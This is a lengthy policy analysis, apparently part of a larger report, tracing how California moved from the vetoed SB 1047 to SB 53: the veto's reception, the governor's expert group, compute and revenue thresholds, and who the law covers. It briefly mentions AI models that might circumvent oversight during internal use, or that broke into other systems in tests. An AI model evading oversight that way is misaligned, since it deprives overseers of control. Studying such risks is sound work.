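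Supporters discussed several responses that they did not adopt. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" behind one large bill that also covered the concerns of unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. Ball hoped they would not turn into "just another generic left-wing cause", and Mowshowitz agreed. Mowshowitz also raised the possibility of calling Newsom's bluff with a much stronger bill that applied to everyone. Another commenter, Daniel Eth, posted polling on a ballot measure, which would have bypassed the governor, but Mowshowitz begged people not to try it.

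### Several readings at once

In his statement, Wiener described the veto as a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" and said that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public". He called the governor's reasons contradictory but promised to work with the governor's experts. He did not accuse Newsom of giving in to the companies, though Olle did later in the same press release. Wiener may have been careful because he would need Newsom's signature on any later bill, but this is a guess.

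Someone can consistently believe that Newsom's stated reasons were weak, that other pressures mattered more, and that he had still committed himself to something useful. Even if he wrote "Safety protocols must be adopted" only to soften his refusal, he would find it awkward to veto a bill requiring them a year later.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought the fight had exposed some companies' calls for responsible AI as "PR aircover", but he was "not discouraged", because the campaign had brought together a bipartisan coalition. He also believed that developers now better understood their existing duty to take reasonable care or risk being found liable. On this view, developers could still be held liable under ordinary negligence law after the veto.

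Wiener also complained about the timing of Newsom's objections. "We would have welcomed this input from his office during the legislative process", he said. The legislature had finished with SB 1047 at the end of August, so Wiener could no longer amend it when Newsom spoke at Dreamforce, and by the time of the veto message he could only start again with a new bill. Newsom said he had offered amendments to the driverless-truck bill, so he could presumably have done the same here. Michael Cohen, also quoted by Mowshowitz, thought this showed that Newsom did not really want broader coverage, since he could have asked Wiener's office for it at any point. That is a fair reason to doubt Newsom's sincerity about small models, but it counts less against his other objections, because critics had been telling Wiener all summer that the bill lacked evidence and regulated the wrong thing.

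The sponsors hardly engaged with Newsom's veto message in their own statements. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said, "we will not be stopped by it." Neither they nor Olle discussed the compute threshold, smaller models or high-risk uses. These were press statements of a few sentences, addressed to supporters after a defeat, and shouldn't be treated as the sponsors' full analysis.

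### How opponents read the same message

Opponents also saw their own arguments in the veto message. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren said that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data" and that the matter belonged at the federal level. Newsom had asked for evidence, but he had also written that a California-only approach might be warranted, which Lofgren did not mention. She had little reason to want a second attempt, since Roll Call reports that she had told Newsom in August that the bill had "very little public safety benefit".

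The California Chamber of Commerce was more accommodating. In a CalChamber (2024) statement, its president, Jennifer Barrera, said the bill "missed the mark in key ways" and would have stifled innovation. For 2025 she asked for clear and consistent definitions, conformity with national standards, advice from computer scientists on what was feasible, and better enforcement against uses of AI that were already illegal. She also offered to work on "the safety and transparency of frontier AI models". Wiener could use her list of requests, and nothing in it required a law to cover small models or to regulate by use.

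Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate", although he had just faulted the bill for leaving smaller models out. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, joked that California's Democrats did not seem to be trying very hard to coordinate. The inconsistency had a practical implication for Wiener. If the people who had wanted the veto did not care about Newsom's complaint about small models, a new bill could probably ignore it without provoking them.

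### What the advocates said later

Wiener had softened by January 2025, when he announced the outline of SB 53. He told KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, that he disagreed with Newsom's decision but respected it. He said the "detailed veto message" showed that the governor "recognizes this is an issue". His office had "immediately" begun talking to supporters and critics after the veto about whether there was a path forward. He said he would look closely at the expert group's recommendations and might adopt some or all of them.

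MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reports that Wiener expanded the bill six months later and summed up one change on social media as "No liability". The sponsors had changed too. Encode Justice was now Encode AI, Calvin had moved there from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and a newer organisation, the Secure AI Project, had joined Encode and Economic Security California Action.

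The sponsors' language had changed more than their membership. Calvin, in a release from Encode AI (2025), said the new bill "builds off the Working Group's insights" and codifies the companies' voluntary commitments. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, cited the Working Group's report as evidence of a growing consensus on transparency. Olle, who had blamed the veto on the power of the tech industry, now spoke of protections "recommended by Gov. Newsom's AI commission". None of them mentioned SB 1047 or the veto. Calvin did not expect the new bill to satisfy everyone, telling Transformer as it neared its final votes that "some of these folks are just never going to be happy".

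Wiener gave his fullest account in October 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53, in an interview with two law scholars on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener 2025). He described SB 1047 as "a liability law", under which a developer that skipped its safety testing was exposed to liability if something bad happened. "That didn't fly," he said, and so SB 53 was a transparency law. He did not say who had rejected the liability approach. He cannot have learned of the objection from the veto message, because Newsom never mentioned liability there.

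Wiener said he began with "the two pieces that were least controversial" from SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster, and waited for the experts before adding anything else. He noted that the expert group's leaders included two opponents of SB 1047 and one person more sympathetic to it.

Wiener rejected the charge that he had drafted SB 1047 in secret. In 2023 he had published an outline and texted the link to investors and technology executives, but he said the response was so quiet that "you could hear a pin drop". He later sent a draft to several people who went on to oppose the bill, though some had told him it looked reasonable. By his account, they, like the governor, raised their objections late. He thought that by the end both sides were arguing about an imaginary bill, bigger than the real one, that reflected their hopes and fears. He called the fight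 "exceptionally painful", and he lost supporters over it.

Memories a year old call for some caution. Wiener thought the veto message had described the bill as creating "its own weather system", but the phrase isn't in it. He may have been remembering something else Newsom said. If so, the mistake suggests that his sense of what the governor wanted came from more than the three-page text.

Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, discussed tactics in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. She said SB 1047 had not really proposed strict liability, meaning liability regardless of fault, but "even the word 'liability' being in the room" seemed to be "politically toxic". She now looked for something that a few companies already did voluntarily and tried to write it into law for all of them. She described politics as a matter of doing things in the right order and knowing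 when "you're actually making things worse by being too aggressive too soon". She thought SB 1047 might have had some of that effect.

Revanur did not regret the first bill, however. It had prepared the legislature, built a coalition and caught Newsom's attention, and she argued that SB 53 might not have passed without it. She called SB 53 probably the strongest bill that Newsom would have signed at the time. That claim is hard to test, and she has an interest in it as a co-sponsor of both bills. She had not given up the lobbying explanation either. She said advocates could make a sensible case and still "get clobbered by industry".

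### What the next bill suggests

These accounts are incomplete. The San Francisco Public Press requested legislative records on who had influenced SB 53, but the Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees and no direct communication with Wiener or his staff. What follows is therefore inference from the bill.

Newsom had complained about the threshold, smaller models and high-risk uses. Wiener began with two provisions that Newsom had not mentioned, which suggests that he did not use the veto message as a drafting guide. He said these provisions were the least controversial, so he seems to have been responding to the opposition he had met in 2024. MultiState reports that some safety advocates were disappointed that this early version had no reporting or auditing duties.

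Dropping liability also fits the lobbying explanation better than it fits Newsom's veto message. Advocates who believed that companies and investors had defeated the bill would naturally remove whatever those opponents had feared most, and Revanur's comments come close to confirming that Encode reasoned this way. But Wiener could also have left liability out because he was following the expert group, whose report contained no serious discussion of it, according to Transformer. He announced "No liability" only after the report had appeared, and outsiders cannot separate the two motives.

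The advocates seem never to have accepted Newsom's case for regulating AI according to how it is used. SB 53 still put its duties on the developers of the largest models, as Mowshowitz had urged, and still used computing power to identify them. The advocates probably still thought Newsom was wrong and judged that he would not insist on regulating by use.

In February 2026 Wiener, by then running for Congress, told a conference in Washington that third-party audits could eventually return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Newsom had not objected to audits in his veto message, but Wiener's remark suggests that he saw Newsom as the obstacle to them.

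## What did the governor's expert group recommend, and how did Wiener use it?

The three experts Newsom named on the day of the veto went on to lead the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. They were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI"; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, the Berkeley dean. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. In an August 2024 commentary quoted in CalChamber's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, she predicted that the bill would "harm our budding AI ecosystem" and blamed its penalties and its restrictions on open-source development. She also had a business interest in the outcome, since her AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

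Newsom had also asked about the use of generative AI, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on frontier models. It left out AI's effects on jobs, the environmental impact of data centres and many specific kinds of misuse. Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for ignoring where a system was used, and some people who commented on the group's draft asked for rules about particular uses, but the group listed that among the topics outside its scope. This helped Wiener, because the governor's own experts wrote mainly about the companies that build the largest models, the same companies SB 1047 had tried to regulate.

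### The March draft and the comments on it

The group published its draft on 18 March 2025. Its outside reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both written to state leaders in support of SB 1047. Wiener praised the draft's "brilliant research and thoughtful recommendations" and said they built on the conversations that the legislature had begun the year before. MultiState was surprised at how closely the draft's principles resembled the vetoed bill. Both called for published safety practices, whistleblower protections and outside checks. But even the final version of the report didn't recommend banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk or requiring developers to be able to shut their models down, as SB 1047 would have done.

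The group received more than 60 responses, at least a quarter each from academics, businesses and non-profit groups. It summarised them without naming the respondents, so outsiders can identify only the organisations that published their own. One was the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, which called the draft "a pretty good start" and suggested improvements in *California's AI Working Group Report is good*. Staff of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, sent several sets of comments. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) commended the group for recognising that AI models and their risks vary too much for every policy to cover the same companies.

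*LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) also included a submission on liability and insurance. The final report mentions insurance only briefly, as a way to make companies care about public safety, and the expert group's list of its changes does not mention liability.

Other commenters wanted the group to explain how disclosure would lead to accountability. Some pointed out that outside evaluation of AI models was an immature field, with few standards and poor access to the models. The group kept its recommendations but revised the text around them. The final version, published on 17 June, added paragraphs on evidence of risk, more on models that companies use internally, and a discussion of protecting whistleblowers who are not employees.

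### Laws that produce evidence

Newsom had refused to sign a law that lacked an empirical basis, and the group agreed that the evidence was incomplete. Following the international safety report that Bengio led, it distinguished well-established harms, such as scams and biased outputs, from risks with "unclear but growing evidence". The second category included the dangers SB 1047 had addressed: AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control.

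Bommasani and colleagues argued that evidence includes simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as harm that has already happened, and they did not conclude that the state should wait. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. They also thought that lawmakers lacked evidence partly because the companies held most of it. So they recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning laws that reveal information through publication requirements, access for outside researchers and accident reports. Lawmakers could then use that information to decide whether they needed stricter rules.

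This was a good answer to the veto message. Newsom had treated evidence as a prerequisite for legislation, and his experts told him that some legislation was the way to get that evidence.

But the argument supports a duty to publish test results much better than a ban on releasing dangerous models, because publishing results produces evidence even if the model turns out to be harmless. A ban produces very little evidence, so its defenders have to show that the danger is serious enough to justify it. Someone who accepted the group's reasoning would probably start with a disclosure law and leave the heavier duties of SB 1047 for later.

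### Tobacco, oil and seat belts

The group's main historical examples were industries that had studied the dangers of their own products and then misled the public. Tobacco companies paid for research in the 1950s that confirmed the link between smoking and disease, while funding public statements that stressed uncertainty. When the federal government first required a warning on cigarette packets, in 1966, the companies lobbied to keep it to one line. The lawsuits that eventually exposed them ended in a 1998 settlement that required them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

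Oil companies followed a similar course. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later predicted global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, yet the company publicly described such projections as speculative.

The group concluded from these cases that companies should have to disclose what they know about their products' risks, and that someone independent should check those disclosures. It said that AI companies did not necessarily share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. Some commenters still thought the comparison was unfair, because AI developers already publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models in tests.

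A more serious problem with the comparison is that much of the evidence was never secret. Independent researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, and academic climate projections agreed with ExxonMobil's. Governments were slow to act anyway, so these cases are poor evidence that disclosure leads to action. They may still apply to AI in one respect, because a larger share of the important evidence about AI is private. A climate scientist could study the atmosphere without ExxonMobil's help, but nobody outside an AI company can test an unreleased model without the company's permission.

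The group also cited pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as examples of successful regulation to argue that safety rules need not ruin an industry. Regulators evaluate pesticides and fine people who misuse them, California limits household steps to 7.5 inches high, and every new American car has had to have seat belts since 1968. None of these rules relies mainly on disclosure, so they support binding safety standards better than they support the milder measures the group recommended for AI.

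### "Trust but verify"

The report's approach was "trust but verify." The state would trust developers to choose their own safety practices, because they know their technology best, but would require them to disclose those practices and let others check their claims.

The group had evidence that developers were disclosing little. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on what they made public. They averaged 31 percent for information about how they reduced risks and 15 percent for information about their models' effects on the world.

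Bommasani and colleagues thought companies could improve on this at little cost, since they already produced much of the information for their own use. Companies could give sensitive commercial details only to the government, and report security flaws to whoever could fix them before making the flaws public. But the group noted that a law forcing companies to publish highly subjective judgments might fail on constitutional grounds, because American courts are more likely to uphold compelled disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial.

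The group thought disclosure alone was not enough. A company can publish a misleading account, as the tobacco companies did, or an honest but mistaken one, because developers do not fully understand their own models. Even complete and accurate disclosure does not help someone a model has already harmed. The group acknowledged the criticism that companies and governments may engage in "transparency washing", publishing documents instead of changing anything. It answered that journalists, researchers and officials can act on information only if it is public, and that lawmakers should plan in advance how to use it.

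For the "verify" half, the group relied heavily on third-party evaluation, meaning testing by people with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. There are many such people, their backgrounds are more varied than those of a company's staff, and they can publish unfavorable results. But many companies' terms of service prohibit such testing, and testers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", a legal protection for good-faith testing. The group supported the idea, and the final version of its report made clear that the protection was for outside researchers, not for AI companies.

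Under this strict definition, the yearly auditor in SB 1047 might not count as a third party, because the developer would have hired them. Elsewhere the group wrote favourably of "third-party auditing", but it never said whether a state should require audits or how often, so supporters and opponents of audits could both quote the group.

### Whistleblowers and accidents

Most whistleblower laws protect employees who report that their employer has broken the law. The group noted that an AI company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may be taking a serious risk without breaking any law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection. The group suggested that lawmakers consider also covering good-faith reports of risk, and asked whether contractors should have the same protection. It warned that wider coverage would cost companies more.

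Its other main proposal was adverse event reporting, in which the government collects accounts of things that have gone wrong. The United States already does this for aircraft accidents and vaccine side effects. For AI, the group preferred mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users. It recommended starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because too many trivial reports would make the important ones hard to find. Officials could expand the list as they learned more. The group admitted that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, and that the state would need staff to read and investigate the reports.

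The group did not recommend new legal liability. It described lawsuits mostly as an expensive result of secrecy, and said companies with open and independently verified safety practices might face fewer of them. It also advised lawmakers against relying on training compute alone to decide which companies to cover.

The expert group did not argue "for or against any particular piece of legislation" in its report, but it described its principles as a package. A bill that covered disclosure but not verification would therefore follow only part of its advice.

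### Was this the analysis Newsom had wanted?

The governor's office described the expert group's report as if it were the analysis Newsom had promised. On the day of the veto, he promised an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The California Governor's Office (2025) said the draft report offered guardrails based on "an empirical, science-based analysis" of the models' capabilities and risks. It used nearly the same words for the final report in June, again without "trajectory."

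The expert group's report mainly surveys other people's research and contains no new measurements or forecasts of its own. It notes that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. But the experts it relied on disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and the group did not endorse any of these views.

The expert group's report did show that evidence that AI models could help people make weapons had grown since the veto. In February 2025 Anthropic said there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons of mass destruction. In May the company applied such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them. In April OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological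 threats. On one virology test, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of the experts.

Much of this evidence came from the companies themselves, and the group thought others should verify their claims. Still, a company's warnings about its own product are easier to believe than its assurances. The evidence weakened the objection that the dangers were purely hypothetical, but it didn't settle which models a law should cover or which duties would make them safer. Newsom had never explained what he meant by a trajectory analysis, so he could accept this one without contradicting himself.

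### How Wiener timed SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the report came out, but the bill was only a statement of intent. On 28 February he announced its first real provisions, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, both kept from SB 1047. The Senate passed this narrow bill 37–0, whereas nine senators had opposed SB 1047 in the final vote.

As a result, Wiener already had a bill in the second house when the experts finished on 17 June. The legislature was due to adjourn on 12 September, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025), so a new bill would have had less than three months to pass both houses. Wiener had already said he might adopt the group's recommendations, so he probably meant the early version to leave room for them.

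Senator Scott Wiener amended the bill on 8 July, three weeks after the final report, and announced the change the next day. The new provisions would require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and to report the most serious safety incidents to the state. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits these provisions to the governor's Working Group.

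A US Senate vote may also have affected the timing. Senators had just voted 99–1 to remove a provision from a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and Wiener mentioned the vote in his announcement. It removed an immediate threat to state AI laws, but he had probably planned to wait for the experts anyway.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the amended bill on 16 July. The committee's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), matches the bill's main parts to passages in the report. The bill's opening findings, in which the legislature explains why it is acting, repeat several of the report's key principles almost word for word.

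When the drafters adapted the report's language, they cut two references to outside checking, which the July bill did not require. The report had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency, but the bill's version of that sentence leaves out third-party evaluations. The bill also drops a reference to "a trust-but-verify approach" from the end of a sentence on the benefits of greater transparency.

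The committee's staff called independent audits a "key element" of the report that the bill did not yet address, and compared a law without them to letting students grade their own exams. Wiener agreed to add yearly audits of whether developers were following their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The signed law did not include this requirement.

### A bill built on the governor's own experts

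Newsom had demanded evidence, chosen the experts to supply it and publicly praised their work as a basis for guardrails. If he had then vetoed a bill that followed their advice, he would have had to explain where either the experts or the bill had gone wrong. The report was also hard to dismiss as the work of safety campaigners, because Li, one of its leaders, had campaigned against SB 1047.

Wiener and the sponsors repeatedly linked SB 53 to the governor's group. In his statement for the Assembly committee, Wiener attributed the group to Newsom three times. The Secure AI Project, one of the sponsors, wrote with its allies that the report "forms the foundation for SB 53", while acknowledging that the report endorsed no bill. Encode AI announced that the amendments would "codify" the group's recommendations.

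In September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, Wiener's office collected endorsements in a press release, *What They Are Saying*. It again presented the bill as enacting the recommendations of experts "convened by Governor Newsom". In his endorsement, Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media gave "great credit" to both Wiener and "Governor Newsom's working group". This framing invited Newsom to treat the bill as partly his own achievement.

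None of the advocates admitted to trying to corner the governor, and they may simply have agreed with the report, which MultiState noted was close to much of what they had wanted in 2024. But who convened the experts doesn't affect whether a disclosure law is a good idea, so the advocates were almost certainly repeating Newsom's name so often to win his signature. Bloomberg Government reported in August that Wiener was working to persuade him.

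The report did not commit Newsom to signing SB 53, because opponents could quote it too. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it, and complained that it diverged from the experts' findings. They cited the experts' advice to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what older tools such as search engines already pose, and argued that the bill's definitions included crimes people could already commit with ordinary software. They also cited the experts' warning that small companies can build risky models, their caution about publishing security details, and Newsom's veto message.

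Even so, Wiener had an easier argument than the one he had lost in 2024, because this time he could negotiate. In 2024, NetChoice had insisted that no amendment could fix SB 1047. Now the Chamber of Commerce was asking him to follow more closely a report that recommended regulation, and it expected that amendments could resolve its concerns.

Newsom also used the experts' authority. When he signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, his office's announcement included a joint statement by Li, Cuéllar and Chayes.

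## Did SB 53 abandon the compute threshold that the veto faulted?

SB 53 kept SB 1047's compute threshold and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Newsom had objected in his veto message to choosing models by cost and computation, but Wiener removed only the cost criterion.

The signed law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a "foundation model" above that threshold. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a frontier model.

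### From training cost to company revenue

SB 1047 covered a model only if it exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, so falling computing prices could have taken large models out of its scope. Wiener removed that weakness when he amended SB 53 on 8 July 2025 to use the compute test alone.

A financial test returned eight days later, this time applied to the company. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that a developer should also need more than $100 million in annual revenue to fall under the bill, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". In September Wiener raised the figure to $500 million and split the bill's duties into two tiers. Every frontier developer now has the basic duties:

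- publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use
- report critical safety incidents to Cal OES
- make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk
- respect the law's whistleblower protections

A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model, and regularly send Cal OES a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

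Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the September changes as narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Most did, but the second tier broadened the bill in one respect. A startup that trained an enormous model and earned $40 million would have had no duties under the July committee's version, but it has the basic ones under the signed law.

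Another September change, which got less attention but may matter more, removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill's requirements. Under the July bill, once a company had trained a single model above 10^26 operations, it had to publish a report for every new foundation model it released, whatever the size. Its safety protocol had to explain how, if at all, it excluded models that posed no material catastrophic risk. That was fairly close to what Newsom had asked for, since compute would have determined which companies were covered and a risk assessment would have determined which of their models needed attention. Now a company that counts as a large frontier developer because of one model above the threshold doesn't have to disclose anything to the public under SB 53 about a model slightly below it. The law only encourages the company to report critical safety incidents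 involving the smaller model.

### Who can change the number

The July bill would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, including by lowering the threshold or replacing it with another measure. But the regulations could not have covered poorer companies or companies well behind the frontier. If the Attorney General found that such companies might create substantial catastrophic risk, the bill called for a proposal to the legislature, which would have had to pass a new law to cover them.

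The September amendments removed this power. The Department of Technology, which oversees the state government's own computer projects, must instead recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first recommendations are due to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and the legislature can ignore them. If it enacts them through an ordinary bill in 2027, the change will normally take effect in January 2028, more than two years after Newsom signed SB 53.

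SB 53 adds a yearly prompt for the legislature to update the law, which it could already do by passing another statute. SB 1047 would have given a state agency the power to change the compute threshold. Newsom's spokesperson was therefore being generous in telling Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

The Department can only advise, whereas that agency would have had the power to act. But the Department's remit is wider in one way. According to the committee's staff, it may recommend definitions based on what models can do, as well as a different amount of computing.

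### What the expert group had advised

The governor's expert group had analysed thresholds in its June 2025 report. It thought training compute worked best as a first filter, an easy way to find the models that deserve a closer look, and it warned that measures of a developer's size can miss important developers. It wanted lawmakers to be able to revise any threshold. In a passage that the committee's staff quote, it said mechanisms should exist to update the numbers and "also to change the metrics altogether".

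The group cited the European Union's AI Act as an example. The Act presumes that a model trained with 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the regulator may also consider factors such as dataset size, energy use, results on capability tests and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to a dangerous model that falls below every numerical threshold.

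SB 53 follows some of this advice. It uses compute as the first filter, adds a second test for the heavier duties, and requires a regular review. The instructions for that review also draw on the group's analysis. The Department of Technology must consider much the same three things the group used to compare thresholds: how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how easy the threshold is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

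But the second test is the developer's revenue, the kind of measure the group had warned about. A company can raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it sells much. Because the law uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a fast-growing company may not face the heavier duties until the following January. The revenue test is defended on the grounds that paperwork is a greater burden for small firms. That is a reason to give them simpler duties, as the law does, but it doesn't make their models safer.

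The bigger departure is that training compute alone determines which models SB 53 covers. No California official can designate a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations, whereas the European regulator can designate models below its own compute threshold.

The instructions for the yearly review may also make it hard to move away from compute. The Department must give weight to early and simple determinations, so it will have trouble recommending a capability test, which a developer can't run until the model exists. The third criterion, outside verification, is a reason to move away from compute, because outsiders can't verify a compute figure that a company keeps to itself, and the short report that SB 53 requires with each frontier model doesn't have to include that figure.

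### Three invented developers

The change of tests did little to address Newsom's complaint. For example, suppose one dollar buys 10^18 operations, the price implied by SB 1047's two thresholds, and three companies each train one model.

Alder, a startup with rich investors and few customers, has trained a large general-purpose model. Birch, an established software company, has trained a general-purpose model as capable as Alder's, using better methods and less than a third of the compute. Cedar, a firm of thirty people, has trained a model on only genetic and protein data, and it is good enough at designing viruses to worry biologists.

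| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| Training cost | $200 million | $60 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue | $40 million | $20 billion | $5 million |
| SB 1047 | All developer duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Basic duties only | Not covered | Not covered |

Only Alder's position differs between the bills. SB 1047 would have applied to Alder in full, including the audits and the release ban. Under SB 53, Alder has to publish a short description of its model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk, even though its model is the largest of the three.

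Birch could easily afford the heavier duties, but its revenue doesn't matter because its model is below the compute line. The law requires no disclosures from Birch, even though its model can do whatever Alder's can. If Birch later trained a second model above the line, it would immediately become a large frontier developer, but the law still wouldn't cover its first model.

Cedar is the company that best fits Newsom's warning about "smaller, specialized models", but SB 53 excludes it for two reasons. Its model is far below the compute threshold, and it isn't a foundation model, because it is neither trained on broad data nor built for general use. SB 1047 did not require generality, so it would have covered a specialised biology model that was big and expensive enough. SB 53 would not cover such a model however much compute was used to train it. On specialised models, SB 53 is therefore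 further from the veto message than SB 1047 was.

The yearly review is also unlikely to help with Cedar. The Department of Technology must review three definitions, but "foundation model" is not one of them, and the law directs the department to keep "frontier model" focused on foundation models at the frontier.

The legislature knew about this gap. In the law's opening findings, it said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In a later finding, it acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". So lawmakers accepted Newsom's point about small models as a prediction and put off acting on it. Waiting is defensible if the danger will appear first in the largest models, but less so for specialised models, whose risks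 may have little to do with what the largest chatbots can do.

SB 53 did not resolve Newsom's complaint about deployment either. A large frontier developer has the same duties whether hospitals use its model to choose treatments or shops use it to answer customers. It has to state the model's intended uses, but nothing else in the law depends on them. SB 53 singles out only one setting, the developer's own premises, where a model may circumvent oversight before anyone else has access to it. That concern is sensible, but Newsom had not raised it. Wiener did soften the objection that "stringent standards" applied to basic functions, but he did so by making the standards less stringent for every function.

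### What counts toward 10^26

Developers now typically follow a model's first long training run, on text and other data, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems or behaving as intended. SB 53's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

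If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first training run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which puts the model over the threshold. The company can't avoid the law by dividing training into stages. Compute used for later updates seems to count too, so a model below the threshold at its first release could cross it a few versions later.

Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A startup that downloads a huge open model and adjusts it slightly would probably not qualify, although the wording leaves some room for argument. Distillation looks like a larger gap. The definition doesn't mention the compute that went into the original large model, so a distilled copy could have much of that model's ability and still fall below the threshold.

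### Whom the threshold covered in 2026

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the committee that had handled SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, after AI models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, she said it was no secret that when SB 53 passed, "no company had met the thresholds in the legislation", and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it now. In CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), she calls this the "primary problem" and then turns to the law's test of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage as a "secondary problem". So she was almost certainly talking first about which companies the law covered, though Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. The obstacle must have been the compute threshold, since companies such as Google earn far more than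 the law's revenue threshold of $500 million a year.

She gave no source, and her account seems to conflict with Wiener's statement to her committee in July 2025. He described the companies that had trained a model with 10^26 operations as "spending hundreds of millions of dollars", as if such companies already existed. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so it is hard to say who was right. If Bauer-Kahan was right, the law covered none of the models that her committee's staff listed that September as examples of modern frontier models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1.

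A law aimed at the next generation of models could reasonably set a threshold that no model has reached yet. The same staff analysis explained that progress in AI "owes mostly to 'scaling'", meaning the use of more resources in training, and cited a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much compute as models had in 2023. On that projection, the leading models would soon be well over the threshold.

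Anthropic's figures suggest that the forecast poorly predicted which models the law would cover. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as saying that many of them used "considerably less", and reports a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. The company therefore seems to count compute roughly as SB 53 does, though it may treat compute used for earlier versions of a model differently.

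"Most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were above the threshold and that several of its Opus models were below it. If he was right, Anthropic is a large frontier developer and has to publish a framework, but the framework need not cover those Opus models. Anthropic could also release them without the report that SB 53 requires for a frontier model. Under the July 2025 bill, it would have had to publish a report for each of them.

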